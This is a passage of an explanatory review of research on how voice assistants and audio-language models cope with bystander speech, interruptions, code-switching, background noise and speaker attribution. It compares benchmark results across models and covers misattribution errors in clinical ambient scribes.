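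A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. One bilingual person could record the bystander's lines in English and Spanish, and the testers could mix each version with the same English main speaker at the same SNR. General mode would show how much of the Spanish the model understands. If it understood the Spanish about as well as the English but declined fewer questions about it in selective mode, the protection would not have carried over to Spanish. The testers should also ask the questions in Spanish, since a model might refuse to answer in English and then answer the same question in Spanish.

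## What does a voice assistant do when someone other than its user speaks?

Many voice assistants stop talking when someone other than their user speaks, and some answer that person. In a 2025 test, OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime answered background speech in 93% of trials and Amazon's Nova Sonic in 1%. But Nova Sonic answered only 24% of the user's own interruptions. Assistants from 2026 mostly ignore a faint background voice while the user is talking, but when the user speaks to someone else in the room, the remark still affects about half of their replies. Nearly all of these results come from English speech.

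### A live assistant gets no question

In the tests described so far, a model received a finished recording and a question about it. A live assistant receives a continuous stream of sound and has to determine whether any of it is a request. A full-duplex assistant, which can listen while it speaks, has to do this even in the middle of an answer.

Suppose the woman's phone is reading her directions to the clinic when the man says, "No, not that one." He may be talking to the phone, to her, or to someone on a call. If the assistant stops for every voice, she may never hear the directions in a busy kitchen. If it ignores every voice while it speaks, she can't stop it when it has found the wrong clinic. And if the man knows the clinic has moved, she would probably want the assistant to listen to him.

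Older systems hardly tried to make this judgement. They treated a turn as over once the sound had stayed below a threshold for about 300 milliseconds, according to Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*. A detector of that kind registers that somebody is speaking but not who it is. In 2022, Alibaba described a customer-service system with a detector tuned to the caller's voice, which filtered out background voices. (Wake words and stored voice samples are other ways to tell an assistant whom to serve.)

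### Four kinds of overlap

Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, played synthetic speech to five assistants while each was in the middle of an answer. The test has four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the assistant hears | Trials | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The user breaks in with a new request | 200 | Answer it |
| Backchannel | The user says "uh-huh" or something similar | 99 | Carry on |
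| Talking to others | The user speaks to another person, 8 dB quieter and with faint echoes | 100 | Carry on |
| Background speech | A different voice talks about something unrelated, 15 dB quieter, with an echo and little sound above 3 kHz | 100 | Carry on |

A reduction of 15 dB leaves about a thirtieth of the power. But the user is silent at that moment, so the background voice is the only speech coming in, and the signal-to-noise ratios of the earlier tests don't apply.

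GPT-4o then classified a transcript of what the assistant said next as responding to the new speech, resuming its earlier answer, expressing uncertainty, or something else, such as an irrelevant reply or silence.

| Assistant | Answered interruptions | Answered talk to others | Answered background speech | Resumed after background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 91% | 93% | 4% |
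| Freeze-Omni (open) | 72% | 58% | 63% | 25% |
| Moshi (open) | 50% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 10% | 1% | 98% |

Subtracting the third column of percentages from the first gives a rough measure of selectivity. An assistant that answered everybody or nobody would score zero. Moshi scores 29 points, Nova Sonic 23 and Freeze-Omni 9, while GPT-4o scores −15 and Gemini −37 because both answered the stranger more often than the user. Moshi's score overstates its selectivity, since it reacted to background speech with irrelevant speech or silence in 71% of trials.

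GPT-4o probably stopped for any voice, which would help explain why it did so badly. On average, it stopped 0.23 seconds after an interruption began and 0.18 seconds after background speech began. That is about the length of a syllable, which is hardly enough to tell what somebody is talking about. After stopping for background speech, it could have resumed its answer, as it did after 70% of backchannels, but it nearly always answered the stranger instead.

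Gemini never answered the user's remarks to other people but answered 70% of the background speech, even though that speech was in a stranger's voice. Remarks to others include phrases such as "Hey Grandma", so Gemini may have relied on the wording and made little use of the voice. This is weak evidence, because the two scenarios also differ in topic, loudness and filtering.

An assistant also may not always need to stop promptly for its user. *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 interruptions in unscripted English conversations. The speaker gave way in 24 of them, and in another 28 kept talking but acknowledged or took up the point. A slow stop is therefore not necessarily a fault. But speakers responded in one of these two ways 85% of the time, so Nova Sonic's 24% still looks low.

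### The assistants of 2026

Those results are for old versions: a GPT-4o Realtime preview from December 2024, Gemini 2.0 and the first Nova Sonic. *People Making Conversation* (2026) dates the release of OpenAI's gpt-realtime to August 2025, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Live to July 2026. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, November 2026) still lists the 2025 results for Gemini and GPT-4o as its commercial comparison. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in the benchmark's own series, instead tests how well assistants use software tools when people hesitate and correct themselves.

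*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. It tested the versions of four commercial assistants available in September 2026. It processed the distracting speech as Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 did, but put it in the middle of the user's turn. For example, a user describing a sofa stops to ask a friend to hold a water bottle, then goes back to describing the sofa. The assistant should stay silent during the aside and then reply without drawing on it. A timing rule checked the silence, and GPT-5.4 judged the reply.

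The table gives percentages of all 200 trials of each kind. "Handled fully" means that the assistant passed both checks.

| Assistant | Background voice: stayed silent | Background voice: handled fully | User's aside: stayed silent | User's aside: handled fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 92.0% | 87.0% | 95.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 94.0% | 89.5% | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| Grok Voice | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 49.5% |
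| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 89.0% | 89.0% | 48.0% | 20.5% |

An assistant's silence during an aside is weak evidence that it recognised it as an aside. The same four assistants also stayed silent through 86% to 99.5% of users' ordinary continuous speech, because the user hadn't finished. Their replies are more informative. GPT-Realtime-2.1 waited through 190 of the 200 asides, but it kept the aside out of its reply in only 102 of those cases. Some of the other 88 replies may be harmless, since Dong and colleagues told the judge to count ambiguous cases as failures.

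Background voices caused much less trouble than asides, which could mean that the new assistants detect a change of speaker. But the background voice was 7 dB quieter than the aside and more heavily filtered, so the assistants may have picked up less of it. A stranger speaking close to the phone would be a harder test.

For speech that arrives while the assistant is talking, as in the 2025 test, the main results combine background voices and asides with three kinds of backchannel. GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking in 57% of these trials, Grok in 68%, Gemini in 70% and Qwen in 73%. The average across all ten models in this part of the test was also 73%, but it was between 85% and 91% for backchannels alone, so it must have been only about 50% for background voices and asides.

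All four commercial assistants stopped every time the user interrupted, and they began a new reply in 78% to 97% of trials. Gemini had the highest rate, at 97%, whereas its 2.0 version had answered a third of interruptions in the earlier test. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but Gemini seems to have become much more likely to give way to its user. Dong and colleagues didn't test an Amazon model, so it isn't clear whether Nova Sonic has changed in the same direction.

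Gemini 2.5, which falls between the two Gemini generations, shows the same imbalance on recordings by actors in Chinese and English. In *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) scored it 79.8 for handling interruptions and 36.5 for "rejection", which covers third-party speech, remarks to others, backchannels and pauses. The winning system in their competition scored 79.3 and 72.2, so an assistant doesn't have to give up one ability to get the other. That system used separate modules for detecting speech, transcribing it and deciding whether to respond.

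Some newer systems have also been tested on the original 2025 benchmark. *HiThink Turn* (2026), a module that decides when an assistant should speak, resumed its earlier answer after 60% of background speech and 87% of remarks to others. That was the best average in its own comparison, which left out Nova Sonic's 98% and 90%. The system built by Chen and colleagues answered background speech only 6% of the time, but it resumed its earlier answer only 23% of the time, so in most trials the user didn't get the rest of the answer.

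### When anybody in the room may ask

So far, the assistant has had one user, and everyone else has been a distraction. An assistant in a living room may have to serve several people. In that case, it can't rely on recognising one voice and has to work out who each remark is meant for.

*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,000 scenes in which three or four people talk near an assistant called Aria. All the speech is synthetic English. In each scene, one request to Aria still needs an answer, while other remarks mention her without asking for anything, address another person or device, or address nobody. Aria should answer the request and otherwise stay quiet, except for a brief "mm-hm".

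Of the eight open systems tested, two failed in opposite ways. PersonaPlex was speaking after 99% of the requests that named Aria, but it also spoke in 96% of the periods when it should have been quiet. Freeze-Omni stayed quiet in 82% of those periods but began an answer to only 1.5% of the requests. MiniCPM-o 4.5 came closest to selective behaviour. It answered 95% of requests and stayed quiet 93% of the time when it should have, but fewer than half of its answers were correct.

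Even when a model is given the words and the speakers, it can fail to recognise that a request is meant for it. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts with every speaker labelled. It chose to answer 95% of the requests that named Aria but only 30% of those that didn't, where the context had to show whom the speaker meant. Naming Aria changed the response rates of the eight speech systems by at most 1.2 percentage points. MiniCPM-o may have worked out the addressee from the context, since it rarely answered requests meant for somebody else. PersonaPlex talked nearly all the time, so its similar rates with and without the name don't show whether it could identify the addressee.

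### The same words in one voice or two

None of these tests shows whether an assistant notices that the speaker has changed, because the wording or the loudness changes too. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces TPI-Bench, a test of third-party interruption (TPI) that keeps the words the same.

The same transcript can mean different things depending on who said each part. For example, a user asks an assistant whether to order the new pasta, and the next words are "No, let's just get the usual." If the user said them, she has changed her mind, but if someone else did, that person has given an opinion and the user hasn't decided yet.

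Half of the test's 4,000 recordings have two synthetic voices. In the other half, a single voice speaks both parts, and the wording is always something one person could plausibly have said. The model hears the whole exchange before it replies in text, so its timing doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues kept only recordings that Whisper transcribed without error, so a wrong reply is unlikely to come from unclear speech.

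A good reply depends on what users want, so a language model judged whether each reply followed a set strategy. Under this strategy, the assistant should take a third party's remark into account if it helps the user, for instance by correcting a mistake or pointing out an obstacle. Otherwise the assistant should answer only the user.

Five existing models did so in 19% to 24% of the two-voice recordings. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio did in 21%, Qwen2.5-Omni in 24% and the newer Qwen3-Omni in 19%. The five models mistook a single speaker for two people only 1% to 13% of the time, but a model that always assumes one speaker would never make that mistake.

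The replies are more direct evidence. For pairs with identical words, Lee and colleagues compared the reply to one voice with the reply to two, using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1. GPT-4o Audio's replies scored 0.93 and Kimi-Audio's 0.99, so the second voice made almost no difference to their replies. Qwen3-Omni's scored 0.39, but that doesn't prove it detected the change, because a model may word its reply differently each time it is given the same recording.

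The low strategy scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Nobody had told them the strategy, and the same judge rated GPT-4o Audio's replies at 4.06 out of 5 for overall helpfulness, compared with 4.16 for the model that Lee and colleagues trained on their strategy. Many of GPT-4o Audio's replies must have been useful even though they didn't follow the strategy.

Telling a model about the second speaker didn't help much. A prompt that mentioned several people in the room raised Qwen2.5-Omni's strategy score from 0.24 to 0.37, but its helpfulness fell from 3.22 to 3.17. The prompt also told the model in each case whether to use or ignore the interruption, which no real assistant would know in advance. According to Lee and colleagues, most of the gain came from ignoring the second remark indiscriminately, and the model still ran the two speakers' words together when it should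 have used the interruption.

An assistant that can't tell speakers apart may act on words from another person or a loudspeaker as if they came from its user.

### Could a change of language give the speaker away?

The third party doesn't clearly speak a different language from the user in any of the tests reported here. The actors' recordings and the 1,290 trials in *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) both cover Chinese and English, but they might never mix the two in one conversation.

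If a user speaks English to a voice assistant and the next remark is in Spanish, that suggests someone else is talking. MT-LLM used this clue very well to transcribe one of several voices. The clue would also help a live assistant decide what to answer. But an assistant that stops talking within a fifth of a second, as GPT-4o did, probably wouldn't have time to use it in deciding whether to stop.

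The clue also fails when one person switches languages. If the woman is bilingual and adds "no, mejor el viernes" (no, Friday is better) to an English request, an assistant that treats every switch as a new speaker will ignore her correction. The paired test could be extended to measure this by having one bilingual person record an English request and a Spanish follow-up, and a second person record the same follow-up. A model that replied to both versions as if the speaker had changed would be relying on the language rather than the voice.

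### Teaching a model to use the voice

Lee and colleagues also built TPI-Train, a set of 88,000 training examples, and used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni. About 80,000 of them have two synthetic voices and cover 26 kinds of interruption. The rest are "hard negatives", in which one voice speaks both parts of an exchange that reads like an interruption, so only the sound shows that nobody interrupted.

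They trained three versions of the model:

| Training | Two voices: followed the strategy | One voice: treated it as an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Interruptions only | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Interruptions and ordinary one-speaker requests | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 0.83 | 0.16 |

After the first round of training, the model reacted as if interrupted slightly more often when there was no real interruption than when there was one, so the middle column alone makes the training look more successful than it was. The model had learned to recognize interruptions by their wording, such as a "no" after a question, regardless of who was speaking.

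Ordinary one-speaker requests helped only a little, presumably because few of them are worded like interruptions, so the model could still distinguish the two kinds of recording by their wording. The hard negatives removed that shortcut, and the error rate on single voices fell to 0.16 while the score on two voices stayed the same. The model must therefore have started to use the sound.

The improvement partly carried over to real speech. Lee and colleagues collected 100 interruptions from meetings, the sitcom *Friends* and their own recordings in echoing rooms and outdoors. The strategy score on these interruptions rose from 0.17 to 0.60, and helpfulness rose from 3.21 to 4.25. With 100 recordings, the margin of error on the 0.60 is about 0.10 either way, so the drop from 0.83 on synthetic speech is probably real.

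But all 100 of those recordings contain an interruption, and there is no matching set of real recordings with only one voice. The version trained only on interruptions, which detected a second speaker in almost every case, might also have scored well on them. It is therefore unknown how often the final model misclassifies a real user's change of mind as another person's remark.

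## Do the failures appear in real recordings, and what is at stake there?

Some of these failures do appear in real recordings. Transcripts become very inaccurate when several conversations take place in the same room, and doctors have found a spouse's medical history in a patient's notes after an AI system listened to the visit. But nobody seems to have published a case from everyday use in which a system mistook competing speech in another language for the target speaker's. The closest evidence comes from conversations between two people speaking different languages, where systems mainly had trouble detecting that the language had changed.

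### What a mixture leaves out

When a tester mixes two clean recordings, the speakers never heard each other. In a real kitchen, a woman might raise her voice over a man's phone call or wait until he pauses. Their voices would also reach the microphone from different distances and echo off the walls.

The choice and position of the microphone can matter a great deal. Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MUSCAT*, recorded the same conversations on three devices at once. One English speaker wore a pair of smart glasses, and on that recording Whisper's word error rate for her or his speech was 15%. On a conferencing device in the middle of the table it was 21%, and on a lower-quality microphone in much the same place it was 39%, for exactly the same words. (Gemini likewise answered fewer questions about the bystander in SH-Bench's real recordings than in its synthetic ones.)

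Real conversation can also be easier to follow because people talking to each other mostly take turns, so overlap can be rare. It makes up about 3.2% of the meeting audio in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026). That recogniser had a word error rate of 53% on overlapping speech, mostly because it left words out, but fixing a good part of this would hardly change the error rate for a whole meeting. Mixtures in which two voices overlap throughout therefore exaggerate how often a meeting recorder would fail. They are closer to a room with two separate conversations, where the groups don't take turns with each other.

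Switching between languages is hard to imitate. Because good recordings of natural switching are scarce, *SCENEBench* used a synthetic voice to read an English passage with about 30% of it machine-translated. One example starts in English, changes to Mandarin for "I want to have a", and returns to English for "trip to England". In MUSCAT's real conversations, people speaking another language often used English words, partly because they had no familiar equivalent for a technical term.

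### Real sounds in artificial scenes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*, went part of the way towards real rooms. They added recorded everyday sounds to clean speech and tested 11 audio-language models on the result. The sounds came from four scenes:

- a pasture, with cows, dogs, hens and sheep
- extreme weather, with rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes
- a classroom, with a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking
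- the outdoors, with children playing, birds, streams and footsteps on grass.

Each mixture has between one and four sounds, looped or cut to the length of the speech and scaled to the same average power. If K unrelated sounds each have the power of the speech, then

SNR = −10 log₁₀ K,

which gives 0 dB for one sound and −6 dB for four. These values are approximate at best, because Zhang and colleagues also write that they fixed the scaling factor at 1, which would leave every sound at its original level.

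The table shows results for Qwen3-Omni in the outdoor scene. Higher is better except for transcription.

| Task | Clean | One sound | Four sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 95.9 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| Questions about a spoken passage | 81.0 | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Following spoken instructions | 82.6 | 70.2 | 17.8 |
| Spoken maths problems | 91.0 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
| Transcription (word error rate) | 1.7 | 5.7 | 557.2 |

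Zhang and colleagues conclude that models keep their basic perception under noise while their reasoning collapses. The maths and gender scores fit that conclusion, but the other tasks fit it less well. Transcription, which they class as perception, collapsed, and models chatted or produced gibberish instead. Scores held up fairly well on questions about a passage, which they class as reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that tasks differ in how many words the model must recognise correctly. Almost any second of speech reveals the speaker's gender, and a passage may offer several clues to an answer, but missing one number in a maths problem leads to a wrong answer. Suppose a problem has six essential words, and the model misses each with a probability of 5.7%, its transcription error rate with one sound. It would recognise all six 0.943⁶ ≈ 70% of the time, and its maths score would fall from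 91% to about 64% without any loss of reasoning ability. The actual score was 63%. The transcription and maths recordings are different, and six is a guess, so this shows only that worse speech recognition alone could explain the drop.

The models transcribed speech worst in the outdoor scene. With three sounds, all 11 models made more errors outdoors than in extreme weather, and Qwen3-Omni's error rate was 260% outdoors, 43% in extreme weather and 5% in the classroom. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to voice-like sounds, which share frequencies with speech. Their example is laughter in the preprint and children playing in the version published in July 2026.

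That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate voices. The outdoor scene also has running water, and the classroom has coughing, which comes from people too. Typing and ticking leave gaps in which the speech is audible, so the classroom may be easy for that reason alone. Some of the mixtures contain a single sound, so the team could compare the sound of children with the sound of streams directly. None of the scenes deliberately includes a competing talker saying something meaningful, so RSA-Bench tests resistance to noise more than selective attention.

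Zhang and colleagues tried cleaning the audio first with four noise-reduction programs, but this often made results worse. For Qwen2-Audio in the classroom scene, all four programs increased transcription errors and lowered maths scores, regardless of the number of sounds. With one sound, the word error rate was 4.2% on the noisy audio and between 5.6% and 12.9% after cleaning. The programs probably distort details of speech that the model relies on, whereas its training data may have included plenty of ordinary noise. However, DeepFilterNet, the most recent of the four, slightly raised scores on questions about passages when there were one or four sounds, though it lowered them when there were two or three. The classroom was the mildest scene, so cleaning had the least room to help there.

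Enhancement can still help human listeners. In *CHiME-9 ECHI*, Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues (2026) ran a competition to enhance four-person conversations in cafeteria-style noise that included competing speech and sound effects. The best entries were substantially more intelligible to listeners and of substantially better quality than the baseline system's output, but objective metrics did not reflect how well the listeners did. So neither those metrics nor a person's judgement that a recording sounds clearer is a safe guide to how well a model will perform on it.

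### Four conversations around one table

*A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) describes MCoRec, a test with real competing conversations. It was part of the ninth CHiME Challenge, a series of competitions on recognising speech in difficult conditions. Up to eight people who know each other sit around a table and hold up to four conversations at once, talking freely about things like work and hobbies. A camera in the middle, 50 centimetres to 2 metres from each person, films all of them and records the sound on a single channel. In some recordings, speech overlap reaches 100%.

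A system has to transcribe each person separately and work out who is talking with whom. Systems that used only the sound had word error rates above the 100% that a blank page would score. Rates can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Suppose a transcript of the woman in the kitchen correctly includes all seven words of "My appointment is on Thursday at nine", but then adds the man's "Mi cita en la clínica es el martes a las siete". The 11 added words make the error rate 11/7, or 157%.

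Adding video roughly halved the errors. The best ready-made audiovisual system had an error rate of 55.4%, and further training on MCoRec recordings lowered it to 49.9%. Most of the remaining errors were added words, as we'd expect if other people's speech leaks into the target's transcript, though Nguyen and colleagues don't report whose words they were. Llama-AVSR, which passes sound and lip movements to a large language model, had a higher error rate, 77.6%.

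Video helps because lip movements carry information about the words and also show which voice is the target's. MCoRec identifies each target by face, so an audio-only system has little information about whose speech to transcribe. Some of its errors therefore probably come from picking the wrong speaker rather than from misrecognizing words.

*BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge* (Klement, Polok and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed entry, which cut the error rate to 33.7% on the development recordings. That entry finished 0.16 percentage points behind the winner in the final evaluation, so even the best systems probably got about a third of the words wrong.

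The system reached that 33.7% after training on about 1,500 hours of artificial overlaps and then on MCoRec's own recordings. When Klement and colleagues replaced the MCoRec recordings with ordinary meetings laid on top of each other, the rate rose only to 37.9%. A system can therefore learn most of what it needs for real recordings from artificial mixtures, even though they leave so much out.

Working out who was talking with whom proved much easier. A text model used the transcripts to rate how similar the topics were for each pair of people, and the groups based on these ratings scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This works because the groups at the table talk about different things. In Koo's benchmark, the distractor also contains a plausible answer to the question, so topic would help much less.

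MCoRec has the competing conversations that most real recordings lack, but Nguyen and colleagues don't describe any mixing of languages.

### Who said it?

*M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models credit statements to the wrong person when they answer questions, which transcription errors don't show. It used nearly 13,000 questions about English conversations, including business meetings, dinner parties and scenes from *Friends*. Some ask for a short answer about something a particular person said. Others ask whether the same person said or did two things, so guessing would score 50%.

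| System | Short answers | Same person? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect transcript with speakers labelled, read by Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 57.9% |
| Automatic transcript with speakers labelled, read by Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 56.2% |
| The same automatic transcript, read by Mistral 24B | 80.7% | 65.4% |
| Voxtral 24B, from the audio | 83.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, from the audio | 77.6% | 57.6% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that models can capture what people said but not who said it, and the scores from the audio are consistent with that. But Llama scored only 57.9% on the second kind of question with a perfect transcript whose labels show who said what. Mistral 24B did better with an error-filled transcript. Much of the failure must therefore come from a small model's trouble with the reasoning or from flaws in the questions, and the test can't show how much trouble telling the voices apart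 adds. Giving a much larger text model the perfect transcripts would help to show whether the reasoning or the questions are at fault.

GPT-4o Audio scored 32% on short-answer questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41%, and both were close to chance on the other questions. Each result comes from a sample of only 100, and newer versions of Gemini have done far better on other tests of identifying who said what.

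*MSU-Bench* gives a better idea of where such errors start. In a version with five models, the paper sorts about 200 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers by cause and attributes 56% to perception and 37% to reasoning. Among wrong answers about how speakers interact, perception accounted for 68%. Gemini scored 0.76 on questions about the setting and the speakers' relationships but 0.51 on those about interaction. A model can often infer the setting from the topic even when it has mixed up the speakers, so a good summary is weak evidence that it knows who said what. MSU-Bench has Chinese and English recordings but doesn't test one language against the other.

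Systems built for a particular setting can do considerably better. In *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), Qwen3-Omni correctly answered 70% of questions about two-person conversations and 66% of those about meetings, while the winning team's system scored 89% and 93%. In the two-person recordings, the average character error rate still rose from 8.6% in sessions with the least overlapping speech to 14.2% in those with the most.

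### One conversation in two languages

MUSCAT has recordings of real conversations in two languages, but no distractor. In six recordings, about 65 minutes in total, an English speaker discusses a scientific paper with someone who speaks German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. Both people understand both languages, but each speaks mainly one.

Recognisers usually need a long recording cut into short pieces, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cut theirs in three ways. People cut the recordings by hand, with one language in each piece. A program trained to tell speakers apart cut them where the speaker seemed to change, and another program used pauses and similar cues. The table gives Whisper's word error rate on recordings from the conferencing device.

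| Languages | By hand | By speaker | By pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 10.9% | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| English and Turkish | 19.9% | 32.5% | 57.4% |
| English and Chinese | 8.2% | 12.9% | 19.3% |
| English and Vietnamese | 12.9% | 24.1% | 31.2% |

Whisper chooses one output language for each piece of audio, so it has trouble when a piece contains two. In one conversation, an English speaker said "Okay, I have another question", and Whisper translated it into German in the transcript. In other places it left out part of what somebody said. An accurate translation counts as a string of wrong words, so these error rates overstate how much meaning was lost. But a reader of the transcript could not tell that the question was asked in English, and might well attribute it to the German speaker.

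Splitting the recordings by speaker reduced errors for every pair of languages. Some errors that look like language problems are therefore failures to detect a change of speaker. English words inside speech in another language remained difficult even when the recordings were split by hand. Whisper got 39% of the English words in German speech wrong, compared with 12% of the German speaker's words overall.

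There are few recordings, with only one conversation in each language other than German. The results also provide little evidence about current audio-language models. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested two audio-language models, SALMONN and Phi-4-multimodal, but both are old, and they ran them only on segments cut by hand.

### The wrong person's illness

The best-documented consequences of wrong attribution are in medical notes. An ambient scribe records a visit and drafts a note for the clinician to check. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians reported that drafts mixed up speakers when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room. One error attributed a spouse's transplant status to the patient. Another occurred when a nurse walked in to discuss someone else's chemotherapy order, and the discussion ended up in the note. This is close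 to a real-life distractor, because the nurse's words would have been plausible in the patient's record.

Labelling the voices correctly doesn't always prevent this, because the scribe also has to identify whom a remark is about. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* describes a man who came with his wife and mentioned that her leg hurt too. The clinician explained that her complaint went into the note because the scribe "can't figure out that it's for the other person".

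These mistakes are easy to miss. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* points out that a note can record a clinician's question as something the patient reported, or a family history as the patient's own, and still read naturally. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and rated all of them excellent at leaving out background noise, but only one effectively filtered out interruptions and unrelated conversation. For products already in use, other people's speech seems harder to filter out than noise.

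Medical Economics (2026) reports a study of 356 notes, sampled from 7,545 that 31 physicians had made with a scribe. Of the sampled notes, 94.7% had no significant errors, and 9.3% contained something the scribe had included by accident. If the sample is representative, about 400 of the 7,545 notes had a significant error. How many of those errors came from attributing a statement to the wrong person is unknown.

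Much less is known about visits in two languages. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, although in places like Singapore patients normally switch languages and relatives join in. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated English-Spanish visits in which the interpreter made mistakes, and the scribes carried some of those mistakes into their notes. A scribe that understood the patient's Spanish could in principle detect that the interpreter's English didn't match. The interpreter is part of the visit, so the scribe should use both voices rather than ignore one.

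None of these studies documents a scribe attributing a competing voice in another language to the patient, but it could plausibly happen. If a patient describes her symptoms in English while her daughter, on the phone in Spanish, lists her own medicines, Koo's results suggest that a model might put the daughter's medicines in the patient's note. A clinician who doesn't understand Spanish would not know from the call that the medicines were the daughter's.

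### Translating the wrong conversation

A live translator can't treat the other language as background, because its user wants to understand that speech. The errors found in MUSCAT would cause problems here. If the system fails to detect a change of speaker, it may translate in the wrong direction or drop the beginning of a reply. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues didn't test live translation, so these consequences are inferred from transcripts.

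A third voice could cause a different problem if it speaks the same language as the person the app is meant to translate. An English-speaking traveller might ask a Spanish pharmacist how many tablets to take, while another customer at the counter says in Spanish that he takes four a day. The app can't use language to separate the two speakers, and the traveller can't tell from the English translation which of them said "four". No published study seems to have recorded this error in practice, but researchers may be able to look for it in the DISPLACE corpora, which Sinhamahapatra and colleagues mention. These contain more than 150 hours of multilingual conversation, including some overlapping speech, with labels for speaker and language.

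## Why does irrelevant speech change a model's answer?

Irrelevant speech seems to change a model's answer in two ways. Any extra audio, even silence, can change an answer in which the model had little confidence. Speech that contains a possible answer is much more disruptive, because the model may adopt that answer. Explanations for why this also happens when the speech is in another language are still conjecture, since nobody seems to have examined a model's internal processing while voices in two languages overlap.

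### Silence is enough

The simplest case is a written question that a model can answer without listening to anything. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave six open models written maths, science and exam questions with unrelated audio attached (silence, artificial noise or everyday sounds). Average accuracy fell only slightly, but many individual answers changed. One model solved 79.15% of the maths problems both with no audio and with five seconds of silence, but 10.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Answers changed more often with longer silences and louder noise, and less often in larger models.

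Silence contains no words, so the meaning of the audio can't be the cause. More likely, any change to the input slightly shifts the model's probabilities. The model writes its solution one token at a time, so one different word near the start can lead to a different result. The remedies that Li and colleagues tried fit this explanation. When the model solved each problem eight times and took the most common answer, the figure fell from 10.2% to 4.3%. Telling the model to focus on the useful input didn't lower the figure, which was 10.5%.

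Li and colleagues didn't check how many answers an irrelevant written sentence would change, so it's unclear how much of this is specific to audio.

### What unrelated speech adds

*Selective Listening* (Sun, Xu and Dou, 2026) repeated the experiment in October 2026 with speech as well as everyday sounds. It paired written questions with random five-second clips of English audiobooks. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The questions are also in English, so this is a same-language test, and because they are written, there is no target voice to follow.

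They measured the effect in two ways. The Influence Rate counts answers that switch between right and wrong when the audio is added:

Influence Rate = (damaged + repaired) / N

Here "damaged" is the number of right answers that became wrong, "repaired" is the number of wrong answers that became right, and N is the number of questions. Accuracy depends on the difference between the same two counts:

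change in accuracy = (repaired − damaged) / N

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without audio. Adding speech makes 6 correct answers wrong and 6 wrong answers correct. Accuracy is still 70%, but the Influence Rate is 12%. If 4 more answers change from one wrong option to another, the Answer Flip, which counts every changed answer, is 16%.

Real results can look much like this. With everyday sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 67.4% to 67.6%, while its Influence Rate was 11.8% and its Answer Flip was 16.1%. The exam has 14,042 questions, so the sounds changed about 820 answers from right to wrong and about 840 from wrong to right.

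The table gives the MMLU results for all four models.

| Model | Accuracy, no audio | Accuracy, with speech | Answer Flip, everyday sounds | Answer Flip, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 67.4% | 66.0% | 16.1% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 60.4% | 59.0% | 21.6% | 25.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 64.0% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| Voxtral-Mini 3B | 57.8% | 56.6% | 37.5% | 39.5% |

Unrelated speech changed more answers than everyday sounds did in every model and on both sets of questions, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the audio being speech. Some of the changes in Voxtral-Mini's answers have nothing to do with audio, because its output is partly random and its answer to the same question sometimes varies.

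Irrelevant audio mostly changed answers that the model had nearly got wrong already. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni with everyday sounds and measured how far the right option led before any audio was added. The lead, measured in logits (the scores a model turns into probabilities), averaged 0.21 for answers that the sounds made wrong and 3.74 for answers that stayed the same. If this is the lead over the strongest rival option, the odds in favour of the right option were about 1.2 to 1 and 42 to 1. The strength of the audio signal inside the model was almost identical in the two groups.

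### Turning the audio down inside the model

Sun and colleagues then looked for the place where the audio has its effect. They took the output z of one part of the audio encoder and multiplied it by a number α between 0 and 1:

z̃ = αz

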